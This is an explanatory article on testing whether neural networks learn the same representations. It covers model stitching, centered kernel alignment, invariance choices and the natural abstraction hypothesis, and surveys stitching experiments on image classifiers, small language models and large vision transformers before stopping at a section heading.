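# Model stitching, centered kernel alignment and relative representations as tests of whether different neural networks learn the same thing

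## What it means for two networks to represent the same thing

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a sentence, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit produces one number, its activation, for every input. Training adjusts the weights, which set how strongly units influence one another, while the architecture (the type, number and width of the layers and how they are connected) stays fixed. Two networks that start from different random weights, or that have different architectures, can perform about equally well on the same task, but similar accuracy does not show whether they process their inputs in the same way.

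Three methods are commonly used to test whether two networks represent the same thing. Model stitching joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another and tests whether the hybrid still works. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar inputs are to one another in each network. Relative representations describe each input by its similarity to a fixed set of reference inputs, which gives both networks a common format. For all three, researchers must first decide what counts as "the same", and several definitions are defensible.

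Each method starts with a matrix of activations. For n inputs and a layer with d units, the matrix has n rows and d columns. Each row is the network's representation of one input, and each column contains one unit's activations across all the inputs. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), uses this convention. Most measures take two such matrices, computed on the same inputs, and return a single number.

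### Two tiny networks

Comparing two matrices column by column, unit 1 with unit 1, fails even in a toy case. Suppose two networks both output the gap between two numbers, $|x_1 - x_2|$. Network A has two hidden ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. The first computes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, the second computes $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$, and the output layer adds them. Network B has three hidden units. Its first unit is ten times A's second, and its other two are each half of A's first. B's output layer divides the first unit's value by ten and adds the other two values to the result.

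| Input | Units of A | Units of B | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 1) | 4, 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |
| (2, 4) | 0, 2 | 20, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (3, 3) | 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| (1, 4) | 0, 3 | 30, 0, 0 | 3 |

The two networks give the same output for every input, and their hidden layers hold the same information. But over these four inputs, the first unit of A and the first unit of B correlate at −0.56. Networks can differ in the order, scale and number of their hidden units and still represent the same information.

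How much of a layer is accidental in this sense depends on the architecture. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) identifies which linear changes to a layer can be exactly cancelled by the next layer's weights, for several types of unit. For ReLU units, these are any reordering combined with any positive rescaling of individual units. For sigmoid units, which map their input into the range from 0 to 1, only reordering can be cancelled. If the layer has no nonlinearity, the next layer can cancel any invertible linear map.

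Reordering and rescaling units does not explain all the differences between real networks. Godfrey and colleagues found, as earlier work had, that networks differing only in their random initialization were not just reordered copies of each other. A useful measure therefore has to ignore more than the order of the units, but it is hard to say how much more.

### What a measure may ignore

A measure is invariant to a change if making that change to either representation doesn't affect the score. The measure therefore cannot distinguish two representations that differ only by such a change, a limitation Klabunde and colleagues point out. Four classes of change matter most, and each contains the one before.

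- Permutations reorder the columns.
- Rotations, together with reflections (the technical term is orthogonal transformations), turn the whole cloud of points without altering any distance or angle between inputs.
- Invertible linear maps may also stretch and shear the cloud, provided that some other linear map undoes the damage.
- Nonlinear recodings may bend it in any way that a suitable function can reverse, as when one network stores a quantity and another stores its cube.

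(Strictly, these classes compare layers of equal width. The step from A to B above is linear and reversible but goes from two columns to three. Most measures also ignore a shift of the whole cloud and a uniform change of its size, which nobody much disputes.)

There is a good argument for treating two representations as the same if they differ only by an invertible linear map. If the next layer is fully connected, its weight matrix can absorb the inverse of the map, leaving the network's output unchanged. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) grant this in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that introduced CKA for comparing networks, but reject the conclusion.

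Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons why a similarity measure should not ignore all invertible linear maps. The first is a theorem. If a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, and no row of its activation matrix is a linear combination of the others, then some invertible linear map turns that representation into any other of the same kind. A measure that ignores all such maps must therefore give every pair of these representations the same score, as it would for layers of 2,048 units tested on 1,000 images. The second reason is that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, learns fastest along the directions in which the activations vary most, so stretching one direction changes what a network goes on to learn. These directions are also similar in networks that start from different random weights, which suggests that scale is part of what the networks have in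 common. Kornblith and colleagues conclude that a measure should ignore only rotation and uniform scaling. A measure that also ignored the rescaling of single axes would ignore every invertible linear map, because each such map is a rotation, then a stretch along the axes, then another rotation (reflections included).

Counting two representations as the same when they differ only by a rotation also has problems. Godfrey and colleagues took a small image classifier with about 87% accuracy, applied a random change just before one of its ReLU layers, froze everything up to that point and retrained the rest. A random rotation lowered accuracy considerably more than a random reordering and rescaling, because ReLU acts on each axis separately, so rotating the axes changes which information it discards. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) object in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*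 that shuffling an image's pixels is a permutation, and so technically a rotation, but it destroys the spatial layout that an image network depends on. Deleting columns of pure noise does no harm, although it isn't invertible and therefore isn't a rotation.

The loosest criterion, which allows any nonlinear recoding, comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "the same information", but it is nearly useless on its own. For any finite set of inputs that two layers both keep distinct, some function maps one layer's activations onto the other's, so the raw pixels would count as equivalent to the last hidden layer of a good classifier. The pixels and the hidden layer differ in how easily the rest of a network can use the information, and any workable measure has to include some assumption about that.

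### Three changes that lose no information

Three simple changes illustrate these choices and can be used to test any measure. Suppose a two-unit layer places three inputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so the first input's nearest neighbor is the second.

The first change is a 45-degree rotation of the plane, which moves the second input to about (0.71, 0.71) and the third to about (−1.41, 1.41). The activations look quite different, but every distance and angle stays the same.

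The second transformation stretches the first axis by a factor of 3. The second input moves to (3, 0) and the other two stay where they are, so the first input's nearest neighbor is now the third. A linear layer can undo this exactly by dividing the first column by 3, but someone who looked only at which inputs are near each other would conclude that the representation had changed.

The third is adding useless noise coordinates. Bansal and colleagues imagine attaching 1,000 columns of random Gaussian numbers to a representation. If each column has a variance of 1, together they add about 2,000 to the squared distance between any two inputs, give or take about 90. The original squared distances in this example were 1, 4 and 5, so noise now determines almost all of the geometry, although any later layer can still read the two original columns.

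None of the three transformations destroys information, so a drop in a score after one of them cannot mean that the two representations share less information. The drop may still reflect a real difference between the networks. Kornblith and colleagues argue that a stretch is such a difference and that a measure should detect it.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Much of the interest in these measures outside machine learning engineering comes from what the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. He uses "abstraction" to mean a summary of some chunk of the world that keeps only the information relevant "far away" from it. For many systems a short summary is enough. *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a sled, whose speed can be predicted from a handful of the enormous number of variables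 that describe the sled and the slope. In his slides, Wentworth hypothesizes that most human concepts are summaries of this kind and that a wide range of cognitive architectures converge on approximately the same ones. If that is right, people and AI systems would have much the same concepts, and it would be far easier to specify to a machine what people care about.

Comparisons between networks provide evidence about whether they converge, and architecture is central to that question. Consider a third network for the toy task, with a single hidden unit that computes $(x_1 - x_2)^2$ and an output layer that takes the square root. It is as accurate as A and B. A's hidden layer also records which of the two numbers was larger, but the third network's does not, because squaring removes the sign. A network built from squaring units has no shorter description of what the task requires, while a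 network built from ReLU units gets the sign as a by-product. The size of the gap is an abstraction that A and the third network share, since both compute it and use it, and it carries the same information in each. They do not share the sign. If different things are simple to express in different architectures, networks that learn from the same world could settle on different summaries of it.

The theory of induction has long faced a similar problem, though the comparison is an analogy and not a measurement on networks. Solomonoff prediction, an idealized scheme for learning from data, gives higher prior probability to hypotheses that a shorter computer program can express. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, recalls that "shorter" depends on the choice of universal Turing machine (roughly, the programming language), and that one standard response is that different priors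 converge as the data accumulate. This response helps less than it might seem to, because two learners that agree on every prediction may still have radically different internal variables, as Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents*. They prove formal conditions under which one learner's variable is guaranteed to be a function of the other's. Such a function may discard information, so this is weaker than sameness up to nonlinear recoding, which requires each variable to be a function of the other. That stronger result follows when both variables meet the conditions. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar*, a post on the Alignment Forum, presents the same problem as a comic puzzle about how two ideal learners in a bar can point at a drink and mean the same kind of drink.

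The hypothesis also comes in weaker and stronger forms. One commenter under *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* separates a "useful" version, on which good short summaries exist, from a "unique" version, on which there is only one natural set of them. The commenter doubts the unique version because human languages, cultures and academic fields already differ in their concepts. Another cites traditional Polynesian navigators, who track an imagined reference island against the stars. They find Western charts very hard to follow, and Western anthropologists had the same difficulty with their method. A reply concedes that not all minds use all abstractions, since people on an equatorial island may never form the concept of snow, but holds that two minds that do have a notion of snow will not have two slightly different ones. On this reading, a low similarity score between networks with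 different tasks would not refute the hypothesis. It would be a much more serious problem if two networks both depended on a concept but carried different information about it.

### Snowflakes and Anna Karenina

Bansal and colleagues describe two extreme pictures of trained networks. In the "snowflakes" picture, networks that differ in random start, architecture or training objective have incompatible internals. In the "Anna Karenina" picture, named after Tolstoy's line that all happy families are alike, all successful networks learn roughly the same representations. If the second picture is right, but not if the first is, the early layers of one good network should plug into another without much loss, and a better network's layers should improve a weaker one. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a bolder version of the second picture, in which networks grow more alike as they get larger,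 even across vision and language.

Neither the Anna Karenina picture nor the natural abstraction hypothesis implies the other. Networks could resemble each other because they share training images, labels and a design, not because of the structure of the world. They could also agree on every important summary but differ in most of their other activations. Wentworth and Lorell think convergence is largely the default in practice. They cite how quickly children learn words, the human-interpretable structure inside neural networks, and the success of experiments that graft or merge networks or compare their representations. Stitching and similarity scores supply this last kind of evidence, so its weight depends on how well those methods work.

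### What a test of equivalence must do

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) noticed that popular measures disagreed even on whether networks that differ only in their random initialization learn similar representations. They proposed judging a measure like a statistical test, by its specificity and sensitivity. A specific measure's score stays high under changes that don't matter, and a sensitive measure's score falls when something important is lost. They judged importance by behavior, such as how accurately a simple classifier could predict a given property from the representation.

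Behavior is limited evidence of whether two networks have similar representations. If the networks behave differently, their representations must differ somewhere, leaving aside differences in the final layer. But Klabunde and colleagues note that networks with similar outputs may still have dissimilar representations, as with the squaring network. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, therefore uses two kinds of ground truth. Some of its tests correlate similarity scores with differences in accuracy between networks. Others base the ground truth on how the experimenters set up groups of models, regardless of the models' outputs. No single measure performed best across all domains.

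A test also needs a known chance level. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, call a similarity score "uninterpretable without a baseline", since many measures do not give unrelated representations a score of zero. They keep one matrix fixed and shuffle the rows of the other, so that the first network's row for a cat might be paired with the second network's row for a truck, then recompute the score. Repeating this many times shows what scores the measure gives when the representations are unrelated. The chance level depends on layer width and the number of inputs, so the same raw score can be strong evidence of agreement for one pair of networks and no evidence for another.

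## How model stitching works and which networks it has joined

Model stitching connects the early layers of one network (the sender) to the late layers of another (the receiver) through a simple adapter (the stitching layer). If the sender's early layers supply the information that the receiver's late layers need, the hybrid should work about as well as the receiver alone. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) introduced the method in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*. They applied it to convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the leading design for image recognition, and called their hybrids "Franken-CNNs".

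### The procedure

1. Freeze both networks, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Cut the sender $f$ after layer $i$ and the receiver $g$ after layer $j$. Keep the sender's layers up to the cut, written $f_{\le i}$, and the receiver's layers beyond it, written $g_{>j}$.
3. Insert a stitching layer $s$, which turns the sender's activations at its cut into activations of the shape that the receiver's next layer takes in.
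4. Train only the stitching layer.
5. Run the hybrid on test inputs and subtract the intact receiver's loss from the hybrid's loss. The difference is the stitching penalty.

(The notation follows *KLAS* (2026), a method that stitches networks together for a better trade-off between accuracy and computing cost.) As a formula, the penalty is

$$\min_{s \in \mathcal{S}} L(g_{>j} \circ s \circ f_{\le i}) - L(g)$$

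where $L$ is the loss or error on the task, the small circles mean that each part feeds the part to its left, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of stitching layers the experimenter allows, such as all linear maps. One advantage of this measure, which Bansal and colleagues stress, is that it has the units of the task. If the penalty is 3 percentage points of error, then replacing the receiver's early layers with the sender's costs 3 points. A penalty of zero or below means that the sender's layers serve the receiver at least as well as its own did. (Bansal and colleagues' text has "non-negative" here, which is a slip.)

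The formula defines the penalty using the best possible stitching layer, but gradient descent only finds a good one, so the measured penalty is usually somewhat too high. A large penalty can mean that the networks are incompatible or that training the stitching layer failed.

Researchers commonly train the stitching layer in one of two ways. Task-loss matching adjusts the layer to lower the hybrid's loss on the task, which usually requires labeled data and always requires backpropagating through the receiver's frozen layers. Direct matching adjusts the layer to reproduce the receiver's activations at the cut. It needs no labels, and for a linear stitching layer it is ordinary regression.

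Fitting a map to the activations can give different results from fitting it to the task loss. In a related experiment on a single network, Lenc and Vedaldi turned images upside down and fitted linear maps that corrected for the flip inside the network. From the third convolutional layer onward, maps fitted to the activations reproduced them more closely than maps fitted to the task loss, but led to less accurate classification. Lenc and Vedaldi used the task loss for their stitches, as did Bansal and colleagues.

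### Why the stitching layer must be weak

A powerful enough stitching layer could learn to recognize objects from scratch, even if the sender was poor and had only preserved the information in the image. The hybrid's success would then not show whether the sender had learned anything useful.

Bansal and colleagues describe stitching as a compromise between two extremes. Connecting two networks without an adapter fails even if they differ only in the order of their units. At the other extreme, retraining all of the receiver's late layers lets them adapt to almost any input. When Bansal and colleagues retrained the upper layers of a 164-layer network on top of lower layers with random weights, the result could be similar to that from a trained sender. Another alternative is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained directly on a layer's activations. Probes compare early layers poorly because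 the classes are not yet linearly separable there, even in a very good network.

The stitching layer is therefore usually a linear map, which can also join layers of different widths. If the sender's layer has 512 units and the receiver's has 768, the stitching layer is a 512-by-768 matrix, often with a constant added to each output.

Convolutional networks need a further restriction. Their layers output a grid with several numbers, called channels, at each position. Bansal and colleagues use a 1×1 convolution, which applies the same small matrix at every position. Connecting two layers with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid this way takes 4,096 weights, compared with more than 4 billion for an unrestricted linear map. A 1×1 convolution also cannot move information between positions, so it cannot repair a representation whose pixels have been shuffled. Larger convolutions, up to 9×9, made little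 difference to the hybrid's error in a check on two networks that differed in their random start.

If the two grids have different sizes, Lenc and Vedaldi resize the sender's grid to match the receiver's. A transformer represents a text or an image as a sequence of vectors called tokens, and the stitching layer applies the same matrix to every token. This works only if each token in the sender covers the same piece of text or image as the token at the same position in the receiver.

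Even a linear stitching layer can learn something, so Bansal and colleagues ran a control with an untrained sender whose weights were random. The penalty was high at deep cuts but low near the input. CKA likewise rates the early layers of a trained network as similar to random ones. The penalty near the input is probably low because a random layer or two scrambles an image without losing much of it, and the receiver still has most of its layers left to process it. A low penalty at a shallow cut is therefore weak evidence that two networks have learned the same thing, while a low penalty at a deep cut, where an untrained sender fails, is much stronger evidence.

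### What a linear stitch can and cannot undo

The three harmless changes from the previous section (a rotation, a stretch and added noise columns) show what a linear stitch ignores. Suppose the receiver uses the original two-unit layer and the sender has a changed version of it. The stitching layer multiplies each row of the sender's activations by a matrix, and in all three cases some matrix restores the original exactly:

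$$S_{\text{rotation}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & -0.71 \\ 0.71 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix} \qquad S_{\text{stretch}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1/3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad S_{\text{noise}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first matrix rotates the plane back by 45 degrees, so that (0.71, 0.71) becomes (1, 0) again. The second divides the first column by 3. The third, which has 1,002 rows, copies the two real columns and multiplies the 1,000 noise columns by zero. The hybrid then behaves exactly like the intact receiver, so the penalty is zero.

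Stitching also works in the other direction for the noise example. If the receiver's late layers don't use its noise columns, the stitching layer can fill those columns with zeros without changing the network's output.

In practice, researchers have to find these matrices by training, and the noise case shows how this can fail. With only three training inputs, a regression on 1,002 columns could fit any target, but the result would be useless on new inputs. Kornblith and colleagues rejected measures that ignore every invertible linear map because of this same difficulty. Stitching mostly avoids it because researchers train the stitching layer on many inputs, usually thousands, and measure the penalty on other inputs.

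The experimenter can also choose a narrower set of stitching layers. With only rotations allowed, rotating a representation doesn't change the penalty, but stretching it can. The set can also be limited to reorderings, so that only they leave the penalty unchanged. Bansal and colleagues see this choice as an advantage because it makes the assumption about what counts as "the same" explicit.

A linear stitch can still miss agreement, as the toy networks from the previous section show. A linear map converts network A's two hidden units into B's three without error, but the third network stores the square of the gap between the two numbers. A's output layer adds its two units, so a hybrid that connects the third network to that layer through a linear stitch can only output a multiple of the squared gap plus a constant. For the four inputs in the earlier table, the correct gaps are 4, 2, 0 and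 3, and the best such hybrid outputs about 4.3, 1.5, 0.5 and 2.7. Its mean squared error is 0.19, compared with zero for A, only because the two networks represent the gap differently.

If the stitching layer could take a square root, the penalty would fall to zero. The two hidden layers would still hold different information, because only A's records which number was larger. A's output layer does not use that fact, so no stitch into it can show whether the fact is missing.

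### Image classifiers

Lenc and Vedaldi's receiver was AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. Its first guess was wrong for 43% of images (its top-1 error) on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The three senders had a similar but not identical structure. One had trained on ImageNet, one on Places (photographs labeled by type of scene) and one on a mixture of the two. The table shows how many percentage points each hybrid added to AlexNet's 43% error.

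| Cut after | ImageNet sender | Mixed sender | Places sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Layer 3 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Layer 4 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| Layer 5 | 7 | 9 | 22 |

Without a trained stitching layer, the error was above 99%, close to guessing. With one, even the worst hybrid classified 35% of the images correctly. The added error grows with depth, and fastest for the sender whose training differed most from AlexNet's. Lenc and Vedaldi concluded that the first two layers are general-purpose codes for images and that the fifth is more specific to the task. The first rows of the table are weaker evidence than they look, because untrained early layers also did well in Bansal and colleagues' control. The third and fourth rows are more informative, at least for the ImageNet sender.

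Bansal and colleagues revived the method in 2021 to test their "Anna Karenina" idea that good networks end up alike. They first stitched pairs of networks that had the same architecture and differed only in their random starting weights. Using CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, they tested a plain five-layer CNN, a vision transformer and several residual networks (a common kind of deep CNN), including one with 164 layers. Wherever they cut the networks, the hybrid's error was at most 3 percentage points higher than the originals'. The result was similar when the two networks had trained on separate sets of images.

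When two networks share a convolutional architecture, a 1×1 stitching layer between them can merge into a neighboring layer. The hybrid then has the same architecture as the original networks, so ordinary training could in principle have produced it. Bansal and colleagues call two networks "stitching-connected" if their hybrids perform about as well as the originals no matter which layer is stitched. They conjecture that this is true of nearly all pairs of networks trained by the same procedure.

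Changing the training objective made little difference either. Self-supervised methods train a network on images without labels, for instance by teaching it to give similar representations to two crops of the same picture. Bansal and colleagues joined networks trained by three of these methods to a network of the same architecture trained on ImageNet labels. The penalty was at most 5 points at any layer.

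Poor labels did more harm, but mainly in the later layers. Bansal and colleagues trained some senders only to tell animals from objects, and others with 10%, 50% or all of their labels replaced by random ones. Except when all the labels were random, the first half of a sender's layers worked as well in a standard CIFAR-10 network as that network's own layers.

Better senders also improved weaker receivers, as the Anna Karenina picture predicts. A receiver trained on 10,000 images became more accurate when its early layers were replaced with those of a network trained on 25,000. Training the sender for longer had the same effect. Wider senders also improved narrower receivers, but not the reverse. These improvements were not guaranteed, because a network trained on more data could have come to rely on complex features that a weaker network's late layers could not use. A symmetric similarity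 score could not have detected the improvement, because it can show that two representations differ but not which is better.

The main weakness of these results as a test of the natural abstraction hypothesis is that sender and receiver nearly always shared a design. They varied in width but never in the type of layer or unit. Bansal and colleagues warn that stitching different architectures "can be tricky and requires a careful choice of the stitching family". Their experiments show that chance, data and training objective matter less than one might have feared, but leave the effect of architecture mostly untested.

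### Language models with different activation functions

Changing the activation function changes a network's architecture slightly. *Softmax linear units*, a 2022 report by the AI company Anthropic, introduced the SoLU activation function to make language models easier to interpret by discouraging units from responding to several unrelated concepts. The more common function, GeLU, acts on each unit separately and multiplies its value $x$ by roughly $\text{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. SoLU multiplies each value by its softmax weight, which also depends on the other units in the layer and strongly favors the largest value. For three units with values 3, 1 and 1, GeLU gives about 2.98, 0.85 and 0.85, while SoLU gives about 2.36, 0.11 and 0.11.

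Language models that use the SoLU and GeLU activation functions do about equally well on a range of tasks. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested whether they are also alike inside. They stitched small models with three or four layers, using a linear map between the models' residual streams. (A transformer's residual stream is the running vector for each token, which every layer reads and adds to.) At every layer they tried, and for both model sizes, feeding the early layers of a SoLU model into the later layers of a GeLU model gave a higher loss than the reverse.

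Brown and colleagues also stitched each model to itself to measure how much of the loss came from imperfect training of the stitching layer. The ideal stitching layer is then the identity map, which changes nothing, so any penalty must come from training. Both mixed hybrids had higher penalties than the GeLU model stitched to itself, which suggests that imperfect training doesn't explain the whole penalty. They conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers, and that GeLU models may form representations with strictly more information that is useful for the task.

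The self-stitching results suggest another explanation for part of the asymmetry. The SoLU model was easier to stitch to itself than the GeLU model was. If SoLU receivers are easier to stitch into, the hybrid with a SoLU receiver would perform better even if both senders carried equally useful information. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the activation function affects what a linear stitch can transfer, but weaker evidence about which model's layers hold more information. The models also had only 9 to 13 million parameters, and Brown and colleagues note that the result may not hold for much larger ones.

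Brown and colleagues also found that, in one case, stitching revealed a difference between models that test accuracy did not. They used copies of BERT, an older language model, that earlier researchers had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies all started from the same pretrained weights and scored almost identically on the standard test. But some relied on a shortcut, labeling a sentence as following from another if it used the same words. Such a model would label "the clerk thanked the judge" as following from "the judge thanked the clerk".

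These models had diverged so little that Brown and colleagues could join them without a stitching layer, a method that had failed completely for Lenc and Vedaldi's separately trained networks. Cuts in the first three quarters of the network barely lowered accuracy. Later cuts lowered it significantly when only one model used the shortcut, but hardly at all when both or neither did. The hybrid had no trainable parts, so the result can't be due to a stitching layer that learned the task.

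### Language models of different sizes

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, stitched smaller and larger models from the same family, trained on the same data. They trained two linear maps (with added constants) together, one from the smaller model's residual stream to the larger one's and one back. They used direct matching and also penalized the maps when sending a vector from either model to the other and back failed to return the original. The table gives each model's next-token prediction loss and the stitching penalty in each direction.

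| Pair | Loss of smaller model | Loss of larger model | Penalty, smaller into larger | Penalty, larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

Chen and colleagues describe the hybrids as performing close to the original models, which seems generous for some of them. A penalty of 0.92 means that the intact receiver gives the correct next token, on geometric average, about 2.5 times the probability that the hybrid gives it. For the penalty of 0.21, the factor is about 1.2.

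In every pair, the better sender made the weaker receiver worse, the opposite of what Bansal and colleagues found. How the stitching layer was trained probably explains much of the difference. Direct matching trains the layer to imitate the receiver's own activations, so even a perfect imitation would perform only as well as the receiver. Task-loss matching lets the layer pass on anything in the sender's layers that helps.

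Chen and colleagues found more specific evidence by using the maps to carry individual features between models. They trained probes to predict properties of the text from the 70M Pythia model's activations, then applied the probes, without retraining, to activations mapped down from the 160M model. Averaged over eight datasets, they were about as accurate as probes trained on the larger model itself.

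They also transferred steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. Their vectors made a model answer in a chosen language other than English. Vectors from the smaller Gemma model worked well in the larger one for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between.

A third test used sparse autoencoders, which break an activation vector down into a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognize. Training one takes a lot of computation. A dictionary transferred from the small Pythia model was clearly worse than one trained on the larger model, partly because it can only cover as many dimensions as the smaller model has. But training that started from the transferred dictionary reached about 90% of explained variance with 30–50% less computation than training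 from scratch, even with the stitching layer included.

These transfers are better evidence of shared abstractions than a low loss, because they concern particular properties and show that the same direction, after a linear map, has the same effect in both models. The language vectors also show that an overall score can hide complete failures for some features. But models in one family share their training data and most of their design, so this is close to the easiest case for agreement across sizes.

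### Large vision models with different training

*Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (Mai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of stitching across different training methods. Mai and colleagues stitched four large vision models that differ in both data and objective. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP2 learned from images paired with text. All four are vision transformers of the size called ViT-L. Two of them divide an image into patches 14 pixels wide and two into patches 16 pixels wide, so Mai and colleagues gave the first pair 336-pixel images and the second pair 384-pixel images, which gives every model a 24 by 24 grid of tokens.

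The main task was to classify satellite images into 62 categories, such as airports and hospitals. A linear classifier on the final features reached 46.7% accuracy with DINOv2 and 53.5% with SigLIP2. The default stitching layer was a small two-layer nonlinear network, which is more flexible than the stitching layers in the earlier experiments.

With DINOv2 as sender and SigLIP2 as receiver, task-loss matching failed badly at shallow cuts, reaching only 25.1% when the cut came after layer 2. Direct matching made the features at the cut agree almost perfectly, but small errors grew as they passed through the receiver's frozen layers, so the final features were quite different.

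Mai and colleagues got much better results by first training the stitching layer to reproduce the receiver's last-layer features, then training it further on the task loss. The table compares accuracies for cuts at three of the 24 layers.

| Training of the stitching layer | Layer 2 | Layer 14 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 25.1% | 62.3% | 68.6% |
| Features at the cut, then task loss | 33.1% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
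| Final features, then task loss | 51.7% | 68.0% | 71.8% |

The two networks and the form of the stitching layer were the same in every row, so the poor results at layer 2 came from how the stitching layer was trained. Mai and colleagues suspect that the signal from the task loss is too weak after passing back through 22 frozen layers to a stitching layer with random weights. Someone using only the task loss would have wrongly concluded that the early layers of these models are incompatible.

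Still, the form of the stitching layer mattered at layer 2. Even with the better training, a linear stitch there reached 26.1% from DINOv2 into SigLIP2 and 50.3% in the reverse direction. At layer 22, the linear stitch was only about 2 points behind the nonlinear one. This is good evidence that the deep layers of these models agree up to a linear map, but the evidence is poor for at least one direction between their early layers.

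The hybrids were also far more accurate than either model with a linear classifier, but most of that gain came from the stitching layer learning the satellite task, not from combining the models. When Mai and colleagues inserted the same stitching layer into DINOv2 alone at layer 22 and trained it in the same way, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 69.9%. The fair comparison is between the hybrid and the two self-stitched models, which reached 59.7% and 62.0% at layer 14 and 69.9% and 68.9% at layer 22. The hybrid beat both, by 6 points at layer 14 and about 2 at layer 22. It also beat both on two other classification tasks, and Mai and colleagues take these results as a sign that the models have complementary strengths.

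CLIP was an exception as a sender. At layer 22, stitching CLIP into DINOv2 gave 64.0%, below DINOv2 stitched to itself, while stitching DINOv2 into CLIP gave 71.9%. CLIP was the weakest model in this test, and its layers had probably discarded details of the satellite images that no receiver could recover. This fits Bansal and colleagues' finding that good senders help weak receivers but not the reverse.

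Mai and colleagues also trained stitching layers at layer 22 on 1.1 million general images, only to match the receiver's final features. These layers never saw the satellite data or its labels, so they could not learn the task. With a linear classifier on top, the hybrid of DINOv2 and SigLIP2 reached 53.8%, against 54.7% when the stitching layer was trained on the satellite images. This is the study's best evidence that the stitch captures a general relation between the two models, although a cut at layer 22 leaves the receiver only two layers of its own. For shallower cuts, the hybrids' success depends on stitching layers trained on the task, which can succeed even between models that have little in common.

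## Why a stitched network can succeed without shared information

A stitching layer trained on the task loss only has to make the receiver give correct answers. It doesn't have to reproduce the receiver's usual activations or carry over the features the receiver normally uses. A classifier can give correct answers with rather little information from the sender.

### The class-mean argument

Suppose the sender's activations at the cut form one tight cluster for each of $k$ classes. Write the centers of the clusters, the class means, as row vectors $m_1, \dots, m_k$, and choose any $k$ points $t_1, \dots, t_k$ in the receiver's activation space. If the class means are linearly independent (none of them is a weighted sum of the others), there is a matrix $S$ with

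$$m_i S = t_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

If the means are the $k$ rows of a matrix $M$ and the targets are the corresponding rows of a matrix $T$, we need a matrix $S$ with $MS = T$. Because the rows of $M$ are linearly independent, some matrix $M^{+}$ makes $MM^{+}$ the identity, so $S = M^{+}T$ is a solution.

Let each $t_i$ be a point that the receiver assigns to class $i$, such as its average activation for that class. The hybrid then correctly classifies every cluster center and any input whose activation is close enough to its cluster's center. The proof does not depend on why an input belongs to its cluster.

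In an example with three classes, the sender sorts images by background color and has three units at the cut. The receiver recognizes the digits 0, 1 and 2 and has two units at the cut. In the test images, every 0 is on a red background, every 1 on green and every 2 on blue.

| Images | Sender's class mean | Receiver's class mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0 on red | (1, 1, 0) | (4, 0) |
| 1 on green | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 4) |
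| 2 on blue | (1, 0, 1) | (4, 4) |

Two of the matrices that send the sender's means to the receiver's are

$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} \qquad S' = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $S$ sends red to the receiver's point for 0, green to its point for 1 and blue to its point for 2. The hybrid classifies every digit correctly, although the sender encodes only color. An image near the red center, at (1.1, 0.9, 0.1), goes to (4.4, 0.4), which is still close to (4, 0). Since $S$ stretches deviations by at most a factor of 4, the hybrid still works if the sender's clusters are up to a quarter as wide as the regions in which the receiver's answer is stable.

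The matrix $S'$ sends red to the point for 1, green to the point for 2 and blue to the point for 0. It also fits exactly, and so would a matrix for any of the other four pairings of colors with digits. Only the training labels determine which pairing the stitching layer learns.

The argument requires the class positions to be linearly independent. If the blue images were at (0.5, 1, 0.5), halfway between the red and green ones, any linear map would keep them halfway between wherever it sent the red and green ones. Independence also requires at least as many units as classes. Ten classes fit easily into a layer with 64 channels, but GPT-2 small has 768 numbers per token and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the argument does not guarantee a good stitch between language models. A 1×1 convolution also has less freedom than the argument assumes. The algebra holds exactly only after a convolutional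 network has averaged its grid into a single vector, just before the final classifier. At earlier cuts, success also depends on the receiver's own layers.

### Color patches, noise and birdsong

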